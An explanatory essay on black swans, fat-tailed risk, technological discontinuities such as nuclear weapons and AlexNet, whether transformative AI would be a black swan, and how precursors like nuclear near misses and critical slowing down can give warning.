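# Black swans and transformative technology: warning signs, time windows and the case for preparing

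## What is a black swan, and how does it differ from other surprises?

A black swan is a rare event that has extreme consequences, that an observer did not expect, and that people explain afterwards as though they could have seen it coming. The Roman poet Juvenal used the phrase for something so rare that it hardly exists, and Europeans believed that all swans were white until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Australia in the seventeenth century. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes on probability, gave the phrase its present meaning, chiefly in his book *The Black Swan* (2007). Writers now apply it to market crashes, wars, epidemics and inventions.

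A transformative technology is one that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and transformative AI is artificial intelligence with effects on that scale. If such technologies come as black swans, there is little point in trying to predict when they will arrive, and a government or company can only make itself robust to surprises in general. If they give warning, it is worth watching for the signs and estimating dates. Part of the disagreement over whether they are black swans is about what "black swan" means.

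### Taleb's three conditions

In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and people concoct explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. His examples include the rise of Hitler, the fall of the Soviet bloc, the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the Internet, so the impact need not be bad. In a footnote to a later printing of the same text, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he added that it is also a black swan when a highly expected event doesn't happen.

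The hindsight condition is odd because it describes what people do after the event rather than the event itself, but it is still useful. If people always find signs afterwards, a list of missed signs drawn up in hindsight is poor evidence that anyone could have read them at the time.

Taleb's best-known illustration of a black swan is a turkey. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), people feed the bird for 1,000 days, and each day adds to its statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 it is slaughtered. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because all of it came from before the slaughter, and the turkey's confidence was highest on the last evening. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) notes that the slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, just as the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for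 the victims but not for the people who planned them. He therefore rejects the idea of an "objective" black swan. Whether an event is a black swan depends on what a particular person expected at a particular date.

### Fat tails

Taleb distinguishes black swans from fat tails, though many readers took his claim to be about fat tails. A probability distribution has fat tails when extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. Black swans come from incomplete knowledge, and fat tails make the consequences of that incompleteness worse.

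Height has thin tails, so if two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. Wealth has fat tails. If two people picked at random have $36 million between them, most likely one has nearly all of it and the other has about $1,000. Taleb draws the formal boundary at the subexponential class of distributions. In these distributions, when a total is large enough, it almost always comes from one very large case rather than several fairly large ones.

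The Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, allows an exact calculation. Let m be the smallest possible value. The chance that a case exceeds some value x is (m/x)^a, and a smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. The top fraction p of cases therefore begins at the x for which (m/x)^a = p. The cases above any x hold a share (m/x)^(a−1) of the total, provided that a is greater than 1. Putting the two together gives

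share of the total held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a).

The physicist Mark Newman derives the same result in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, with an exponent that is larger by one because he defines it on the density. Some values:

| Exponent a | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 28% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 1% |
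| 3 | 34% | 5% | 0.2% |

The top row is the 80/20 rule, which holds exactly when a equals ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16, according to *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013). By comparison, if men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest 1% account for about 1.1% of the total height.

A long quiet record, like the turkey's, is weak evidence of safety if the damage from a kind of disaster follows a fat-tailed distribution like the one in the top row. A historian with fifty such disasters on file has a 60% chance of having none from the worst 1% (0.99 to the power 50), and the average damage among the other 99% is less than half the true average. The middle of a fat-tailed distribution can also look calmer than that of a bell curve. Taleb puts the share of observations within one standard deviation of the mean at 75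 to 95% for financial markets, compared with 68% for a bell curve.

When a is 1 or less, the average has no finite value. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* fits a power law to 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to the combatants' populations, and gives an exponent of 0.80 in the notation used here. The fit must fail somewhere in the tail, because no war can kill more people than exist. Newman also warns that his error margins don't account for the possibility that a power law is the wrong model. The exponent is hard to estimate. Taleb made more than 40,000 estimates of it from samples of economic data and found an average error above 1. Raising it from 2 to 3 in the table is enough to halve the share of the top 1%. The calculation therefore explains why extremes matter but doesn't give a reliable figure for how much.

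### Grey swans, wild cards and dragon kings

A grey swan is a high-impact event that people know is possible but neglect because they think it unlikely, such as a great earthquake on a mapped fault under a large city. Taleb uses the term a little more technically, for large, very rare deviations that are still consistent with a statistical model. He adds that whether an event is grey or black depends on the model, so an event that is grey to someone using a power law is black to someone using a bell curve.

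Wild cards are a tool of foresight studies, the organised practice of thinking through possible futures for governments and companies. A wild card is an improbable, high-impact event that planners include in a scenario to test whether their plans would survive it. Because the planners have already imagined the event, it cannot be a black swan to them. But imagining an event is not enough reason to spend money preparing for it. *Dragons, black swans and decisions* (2020) asks whether thousands of books about fire-breathing dragons would justify an "Anti-Dragon Defense Shield".

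The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that is too large even for the fat-tailed distribution that fits smaller events of the same kind. A standard example is the size of Paris relative to other French cities. In a pure Pareto distribution, the largest event differs from the small ones only in size, whereas a dragon king needs an additional mechanism, such as feedback that amplifies a disturbance. Sornette holds that such mechanisms can make these events partly predictable.

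*On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans* (Glette-Iversen and Aven, 2021) found that the relationship between these metaphors was still unclear after considerable research. One likely reason is that each term sorts events by a different property. "Black swan" refers to what an observer knew, "dragon king" to how the event came about, and "wild card" to what a planner did with the idea. The 2008 financial crisis could have been a dragon king by its mechanism, a black swan to most shareholders and a grey swan to the few traders who had bet on it.

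### Unknown to whom?

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, took the dependence on the observer and made a classification of it. For Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, a black swan is an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge or beliefs, and it comes in three types:

- events unknown to everyone;
- events unknown to the analyst, although other people know of them;
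- events that the analyst knows of but gives a negligible probability, and so does not believe will occur.

Pure cases of an event unknown to everyone are hard to find. Aviation writers used to cite the metal fatigue that broke up Comet airliners in the 1950s, but railway engineers had studied fatigue in axles a century earlier. Taleb's own examples are mostly events unknown to the analyst, since the butcher knew about the slaughter and the hijackers knew about the attacks. The bird itself is another such case. *Dragons, black swans and decisions* notes that black swans surprised Willem de Vlamingh, the Dutch captain who came upon them in 1697, but not the inhabitants of Australia. Europeans might have known sooner, because another Dutch skipper, Antony Caen, had reported black swans in 1636, but people at home were sceptical, according to Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological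 investigation of unimaginable events*. On that account, the original black swan was an event judged negligible for anyone who had heard Caen's report.

The types call for different remedies. An analyst can ask what other people know and recheck a probability that looks too small, but can't look up what nobody knows. Offshore Norge, the Norwegian petroleum industry's body, urges its members in *Black Swans* to "detect the black swans in time", which makes sense only for events that somebody knows of or has dismissed. For this reason, some risk researchers would keep the name for events unknown to everyone, and they regard Aven's wider use as bad for risk management. The events he includes because they were judged negligible do overlap heavily with grey swans. Flage and Aven (2015) add a separate concept, emerging risk, for cases where knowledge is weak but includes some justified belief that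 a new type of event could occur. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), who came to the subject from economics, found few attempts to relate Taleb's term systematically to the "unknown unknowns" that the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld had made famous.

Aven's scheme does not explain why people dismiss an event that can happen. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes that black swans can arise even in a world that does not change, when people misperceive how likely an event is and what it is worth. Machine learning researchers have mostly assumed that black swans come from a changing world, in which old data stop applying. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which each action leads from one state to another with some probability and brings some reward. In this model, this kind of black swan is a combination of state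 and action that people perceive as impossible, although it has a small chance of occurring, and whose reward they overestimate.

In the simplest versions of the model, with a single decision or only two states, a person with distorted perceptions still picks the best action because the distortion doesn't change the order of the options. Lee and colleagues prove that the person can choose wrongly when there are three states and two steps. Longer experience does not fix this because, unlike the turkey, the person has adequate data but misreads it. The person's estimates converge on the distorted picture, leaving a minimum error that depends on how badly people misjudge the rewards and on the number and probability of such events.

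The paper's real-world example is weaker than its mathematics. Lee and colleagues write that the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within 72 hours, without any precursor, and that only investors' perception changed. But a rival, Bear Stearns, had collapsed six months earlier, and a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so a change in their perception changes the bank's situation. One of the paper's propositions also blurs the distinction, because it counts any changing world as stable over a short enough interval, so every black swan can qualify for their class.

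### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, as with a roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where they cannot, as with whether two countries will be at war in thirty years. Santoli and Siebenbrunner explain that decision theorists often take Knightian uncertainty to mean that a person knows the possible outcomes and their payoffs but not their probabilities. Such a person can still follow a rule like maximin, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. But even this rule cannot account for an event that nobody has imagined, because the event is missing from the list of outcomes.

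Santoli and Siebenbrunner also offer a proof that unimaginable events must occur. They assume that some event that occurs is so bad that nobody can imagine a worse one, and that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs. It follows that something worse than the first event occurs, and nobody can have imagined it. The reasoning is valid, but the second assumption requires an endless series of ever worse actual events, which is hard to accept on a planet with finitely many people. The distinction between missing probabilities and missing outcomes does not depend on this proof.

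Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. For example, two experts may each be confident in a different probability, leaving the ministry they advise without an agreed figure to act on.

Precursors and time windows matter for technologies that have not yet arrived. A precursor is an observable event or measurement that tends to come before a larger event and shares some of its causes, as small leaks may come before a dam fails. A time window is a range of dates with a stated probability that the event falls inside it, such as an even chance that a given machine will first be built between 2035 and 2050. A grey swan can have both, but neither helps someone facing a black swan in Taleb's strict sense, because nobody can put dates on an event they have not considered.

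### The label as an excuse

The main objection to the term "black swan" is to how people use it after disasters. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering, argues that people in government and industry use "black swan" and "perfect storm" too freely, as an excuse for poor planning. She keeps "black swan" for an event that is impossible to imagine because nobody has known anything like it, and "perfect storm" for several familiar forces that combine into something worse than their sum. An editorial by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) that took up her argument lists disasters that people have called black swans, including Hurricane Katrina, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

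Taleb's definition leaves some room for this abuse. If a black swan exists only relative to an observer, an official who never looked can truthfully claim to have met one. But under his hindsight condition, the official's critics may be finding a pattern that was not visible beforehand. The way to decide between them is to check what people wrote before the event. For Fukushima, the written record undermines the excuse, because geologists had already found deposits from a great tsunami that struck the same coast in 869.

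## Have transformative technologies been black swans, and would transformative AI be one?

Taleb counts the spread of the Internet among his black swans, and many other inventions seem to belong on his list. But an invention can surprise people in several ways, which don't always occur together. A measured quantity, such as the speed of a message or the power of a bomb, can suddenly rise far above its earlier trend. The people closest to the work can be wrong about whether it will succeed, or when. An invention that arrives roughly as they expected can still have effects that nobody foresaw.

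The Internet was a surprise mainly in its effects. Few people foresaw what it would do to newspapers or shops, but insiders saw the network itself coming. J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both run the US defence office that paid for the Internet's forerunner, wrote about online communities in 1968. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, also reports no jump in the capacity of communication links between 1840 and 2015 worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

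### Jumps in measured trends

The AI Impacts investigation is the most systematic attempt to find out how often technologies leap ahead of their trends. It covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new machine that takes it to 800 has produced 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lies well outside any plausible continuation. Whether a jump is robust is a subjective judgement.

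Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 of them, or 32%, had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
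| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
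| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

A jump in a trend is a poor guide to how much an invention matters, because several of these events changed very little and some of the most celebrated inventions are missing from the list. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found no jump in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, partly because an earlier drug already worked. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 produced at most a moderate jump in unreliable data, and US cotton production was growing as fast before it as after it. The printing press shows up more clearly as a change in growth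 rate, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43. Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship, that nobody was trying to maximise for its own sake.

A jump also doesn't have to surprise anyone. A ballistic missile coasts unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it reaches about 7,000 knots. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds in the years before 1957. Grace points out that anyone who plotted both could have forecast a leap in delivery speed once rockets had the range. The jump from the 1919 flight had a similar cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but that progress didn't count towards the Atlantic record until a plane could carry enough fuel to cross.

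The figure of 32% is best read as a loose upper bound. The researchers asked for suggestions, offered a bounty for good ones and chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so an ordinary trend should have fewer. A smaller bias in the other direction is that they studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The figure also covers long stretches of history. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or about a 5% chance of a jump over fifty years (1 − 0.999^50).

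The size of a jump also depends on how you extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a steeper curve that pointed to ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

### A less selective count

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also checked some of the AI Impacts work on ships, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had not been thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed big to him, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts'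 stricter test, which lowers the share to 8%.

The sample is small, so the true rates would be uncertain even if every judgement were right. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 37% for 12 cases out of 50, and about 3% to 19% for 4 out of 50. One person also made all the judgements, mostly from encyclopedia articles. Sempere himself warned that somebody interested in discontinuities would tend to find too many.

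Another objection was that Sempere's list mixed broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it would probably include a discontinuity somewhere even if discontinuities were rare. Sempere split the list to check and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group, although moderate ones were more common in the broad fields. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because the list was already small before he split it.

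A more basic criticism is that, with enough archival work, a historian can make almost any development look continuous by finding some measure that rose smoothly. European shipbuilding improved gradually over centuries, but the Aztecs had no record of this and couldn't have used it to predict the arrival of Spanish ships. The counts are still useful to people who follow a trend and need to know how often it breaks. But whether an event is a black swan depends on what an observer expected, which neither count measures.

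### Nuclear weapons and AlexNet

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps on record. Explosives are usually compared by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. For the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945, the figure was about 4,500. That is about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 on other assumptions about the trend.

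The cost of explosive power did not jump in the same way in 1945. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding factories and research. TNT had cost around $10,400 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign of a sudden change in cost.

AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of them, while every entrant in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement equalled three, four or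 six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how one measures error, but the estimate rests on only two years of earlier data.

On the AI Impacts scale, then, AlexNet was not even a moderate discontinuity. Yet Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. The same approach led to ChatGPT a decade later.

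Part of this contrast comes from measuring jumps in years of progress at the old pace. For explosives, a hundred years of progress at that pace meant an improvement of only 15%. In a field where the main measure doubles every year, a hundred-year jump would need an improvement by a factor of about 10^30, and even a ten-year jump would need a factor of about 1,000. Fast-moving fields can therefore change a great deal without producing a large discontinuity. A finding that AI progress has been smooth in this sense is weak evidence of how much it will surprise people.

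### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

People who argue that experts can't see breakthroughs coming often cite a story from 1933. On 12 September, *The Times* reported a talk in which Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". In the popular version, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read this, crossed a London street and invented the nuclear chain reaction, all within a day.

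Rutherford's remark was narrower than it sounds. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, he was discussing atoms bombarded with protons from a new accelerator, and that method does use far more energy than it yields. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, describes him as already doubtful that anyone could tame the atom. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release the energy, but played the prospect down because he feared the weapons that would follow. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a sincere forecast. Either way, it is weak evidence that experts misjudge what is possible.

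The date of Szilard's idea is uncertain too. The historian Richard Rhodes places it on the morning of 12 September, but Szilard's 1960 typescript, *England 1933*, gives only "the Fall of 1933". BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story twice with slightly different details. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* puts him in the audience at Rutherford's talk, but in the BBC's account he had read a report of it.

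Szilard saw that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, but he knew of no such element. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, examined the resulting patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found that it relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed and named no fuel that would work. One of its sample reactions would have consumed energy rather than releasing it. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that physicists of the time could reasonably have ignored it.

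Szilard himself eventually gave up. According to his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei when they absorb neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons that a chain reaction would need.

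Other insiders still disagreed about how likely a chain reaction was. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter in the field, called it a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard and his friends warned the US Navy, which did little, and then drafted the letter about uranium to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939.

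The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) counts the chain reaction among Szilard's successful predictions and notes that he patented it eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. The idea he patented still lacked its central part, and the discovery of fission came only about six and a half years before the weapon. Popular accounts tend not to distinguish these two lead times. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, goes straight from the London street to Fermi's 10%, although more than five years and the discovery of fission lie between them.

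So the surprise for physicists was fission in 1938, not the bomb in 1945. Even fission had been suggested earlier. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack wrote that uranium might be breaking into large pieces in Fermi's experiments. She was right, but hardly anyone followed up on her suggestion. For most of the public, the bomb came without warning because the governments building it kept the work secret.

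### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Another popular example is that Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away only two years before he achieved it. The story comes from a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he recalled, as a joke against himself, saying this to his brother Orville in 1901 after a discouraging season with gliders. He may well have said it, but nobody recorded it at the time.

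In a letter of January 1908 (Wright, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*), Wilbur held to his prediction that anyone working independently would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight. Later that month Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. How independent they were is debatable, since Europeans had followed reports of the Wrights' work for years and saw Wilbur fly in August 1908. Still, Wilbur knew more about flying than anyone else, and he seems to have expected his rivals to take longer than they did.

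The public learned of the aeroplane years after its invention. The Wrights first flew in December 1903 and had a practical aeroplane by October 1905. According to American Heritage, the press and public still did not know of them then. They did not fly again until 1908, when they gave their first public demonstrations. Newspaper readers who were astonished in 1908 were therefore reacting nearly five years after the first flight. The possibility of flight should not have astonished anyone, since inventors had been attempting it in public for decades.

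### Would artificial general intelligence be a black swan?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. McAleese (2022), in *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, asks what would follow if its creation were a black swan. He derives four claims:

- forecasters will find it hard to say when AGI will arrive;
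- they will find it just as hard to say what it will do to the world;
- its impact could be extreme, up to human extinction;
- past experience and analogies will be of little help.

The first claim rests on a contrast between breakthroughs and thin-tailed quantities such as height. We can guess a person's height well from many earlier cases, but a breakthrough happens only once. Research impact has fat tails, so a single person or a small group may make the decisive discovery. Nobody knows how hard AGI is to build or which trends matter most. People may not even recognise the first AGI, because its strengths and weaknesses will probably differ from a person's.

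McAleese warns against vivid stories about AGI's effects. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, so "AGI takes over the world and turns it into paperclips" can't be more likely than "AGI takes over the world", even if it is easier to picture. He advises readers to give any one detailed scenario a low probability and to prepare for a wide range of scenarios, including ones where AGI arrives early and ones where it arrives late.

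Much of this advice is sound, but it doesn't show that AGI is a black swan. McAleese says his claims are conditional on treating it as one, so they can't also be evidence that it is. His historical support is also weaker than it looks, because he relies on popular versions of the Rutherford and Wright stories.

The main objection came in the first comment on the essay, where a reader wrote that people have predicted AGI for ages, "just not the exact shape or timing". This is correct. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. McAleese partly concedes the point in the essay, where he calls AGI a known unknown and says that black swans are usually unknown unknowns. In the comments he also disagrees with Taleb, who recommends resilience over prediction. McAleese doubts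 that resilience would be enough for AGI and would rather imagine many scenarios, so that unknown unknowns become known unknowns. The events in those scenarios would be wild cards rather than black swans.

### What could still surprise

Everyone who follows the subject already knows about the possibility of transformative AI. It could still surprise people who have heard of it but give it a negligible probability, and for them it would be a black swan under Aven's wider definition. A published prediction doesn't prevent such surprise. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Szilard read it shortly before he left Berlin, and it did not occur to him that the prediction might come true.

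The date a transformative technology arrives could surprise almost anyone. Szilard gave up on the chain reaction in the same month as the discovery that made it possible, and Wilbur Wright expected his rivals to take longer than they did. But a surprising date is not automatically a black swan. If a forecaster gives an early arrival a 10% chance and it happens, the forecaster had already considered it possible. For a planner who had rounded the 10% down to zero, the same event would be a grey swan.

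The form a transformative technology will take is harder to anticipate. Szilard was right about neutrons and chain reactions but wrong about nearly everything else in his patent. His preparation still helped him understand what fission meant as soon as he heard of it. In AI, people can disagree about the significance of a demonstration even after seeing it. Hsu reports that veteran computer vision researchers were unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in October 2012, while Yann LeCun, who had built similar networks, called it a turning point.

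A similar dispute followed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Sempere thought it might have been a discontinuity. Partly for that reason, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI would see a large, robust jump at some point to about 30%, though he admitted that he had not reached this figure in a principled way. Critics replied that GPT-3 had followed a known relation between a model's size and how well it predicts text, so any jump was in spending rather than in technology. Others answered that a useful skill, such as writing computer code, can appear abruptly even while text prediction improves smoothly.

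A technology's effects are the part most likely to surprise people, because even those who are right about the technology can be wrong about its consequences. In 1917, during a war fought partly from the air, Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

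## Do such events give warning, and can it be read in time?

Geologists had found traces of the tsunami of 869 before the Fukushima disaster, and Ida Noddack suggested fission four years before Hahn and Strassmann found evidence of it. Neither warning changed much. A precursor is useful only if people can tell it apart from the many signs that no event follows, and it comes early enough for them to act. You can judge a sign by its hit rate (the share of events it precedes), its false-alarm rate (how often it appears when no event is coming) and its lead time (the gap between the sign and the event).

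### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a warning sign appears before it in 80% of the years with a disaster but also in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years we would expect 20 disasters, 16 of them after the sign. The sign would also appear in 98 of the 980 quiet years. Only 16 of the 114 warnings would be followed by a disaster, so the sign raises the chance of a disaster from 2% to about 14%.

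The same calculation is quicker with odds. The sign is eight times as common before a disaster as otherwise, so odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49. To raise the chance of a disaster to 50%, the sign would have to be 49 times as common. At the same hit rate, that requires a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. A second sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 57% if it were independent of the first, but two signs with a common cause may be little more informative than one. A year without the sign lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

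For a technology that has never arrived, observers can estimate the false-alarm rate from the years in which nothing happened, but they have no events from which to estimate the hit rate. If the hit rate in this example could be anything from 20% to 100%, the chance of a disaster after an alarm could be anything from 4% to 17%.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Because nuclear disasters are rare, regulators in the United States study near misses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The NRC uses the programme to try to anticipate severe damage to a reactor's core, which contains the fuel.

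The analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts from a fault and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. For a real event, they mark what failed as failed and use estimated probabilities for the rest. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the operators then had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, which is called its conditional core damage probability.

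Some faults are found without having started an accident, such as a broken generator that nobody needed. For these, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million, or somewhat higher for some shutdowns, and for a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand. According to NRC, a combination of faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002 reached the "significant" threshold.

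Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of years reactors have run gives an estimated accident rate. The programme's first report covered about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate fell to 0.16.

US plants have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident. We would have expected about nine at the first rate and about 0.6 at the second. The second estimate fits the record, but so would a much lower rate. The first may still have been right for its own period, because regulators required many changes to plants after Three Mile Island.

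The method depends on unusually good reporting. The law requires plants to report failures of their safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors on site who would notice an omission. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 165 reports issued that year. Reviewers set aside 141, analysed the other 24 and ended up with ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report. In one of the ten, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

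The number of near misses is a poor measure of the danger, because a few can account for most of the risk. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two losses of outside power accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Under the 80/20 distribution, the top two would account for a similar share, about 61%.

Even in this industry, analysts can't score every event. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they couldn't practically analyse. Sattison warns against reading a long-run trend into the programme's reports, because the models and selection criteria changed so often. He adds that if a noteworthy event doesn't fit anywhere in the risk models, the models may be inadequate.

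For a new technology, almost every event is of that kind. People can collect near misses, such as the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, but no agreed event tree links them to a catastrophe. One analyst could estimate that an incident had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, another could say one in a million, and there would be no failure data to show which was closer. The technology also changes quickly, so failure rates from one year may not apply to the next.

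### Slowing down before a tipping point

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues described a different kind of sign in *Nature* in 2009. Some systems have a tipping point, beyond which they move into another state and don't easily return, as when a clear lake turns murky. As such a system approaches that point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. An observer can look for this effect without knowing every cause.

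In the simplest model, each measurement's distance from equilibrium is a fraction α of the previous distance plus a random shock. The variance of the measurements, which reflects how widely they swing, is then

variance = (variance of the shocks) / (1 − α²).

Slower recovery means α is closer to 1. The variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks when α is 0.5, 5.3 times when α is 0.9, and 50 times when α is 0.99. Before the system tips, successive measurements should therefore become more alike while the swings grow wider.

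Widening swings can warn of a tipping point when a system drifts slowly towards it, the shocks are small, and someone measures the system often over a long period. This warning fails when one large shock tips a system that was still far from the threshold, or when conditions change too fast for a pattern to build up. The swings can also widen simply because the shocks have become larger.

Much of the evidence for warning signs comes from looking back at records that ended in a collapse. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings used simulations to show that selecting records this way can produce apparent warnings even in systems that tipped purely by chance.

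Critical slowing down is of little use for predicting when an invention will arrive. Physics before 1938 was not a system in equilibrium that discoveries kept disturbing, so there was no recovery time to measure. The method might apply to a market or an ecosystem that a new technology puts under strain, if there is a long record to analyze.

### Dragon kings and runaway growth

Sornette thinks dragon kings are partly predictable because they arise from an extra mechanism, such as feedback, that someone monitoring the system might detect. If events follow a pure power law, nothing distinctive should come before the largest ones.

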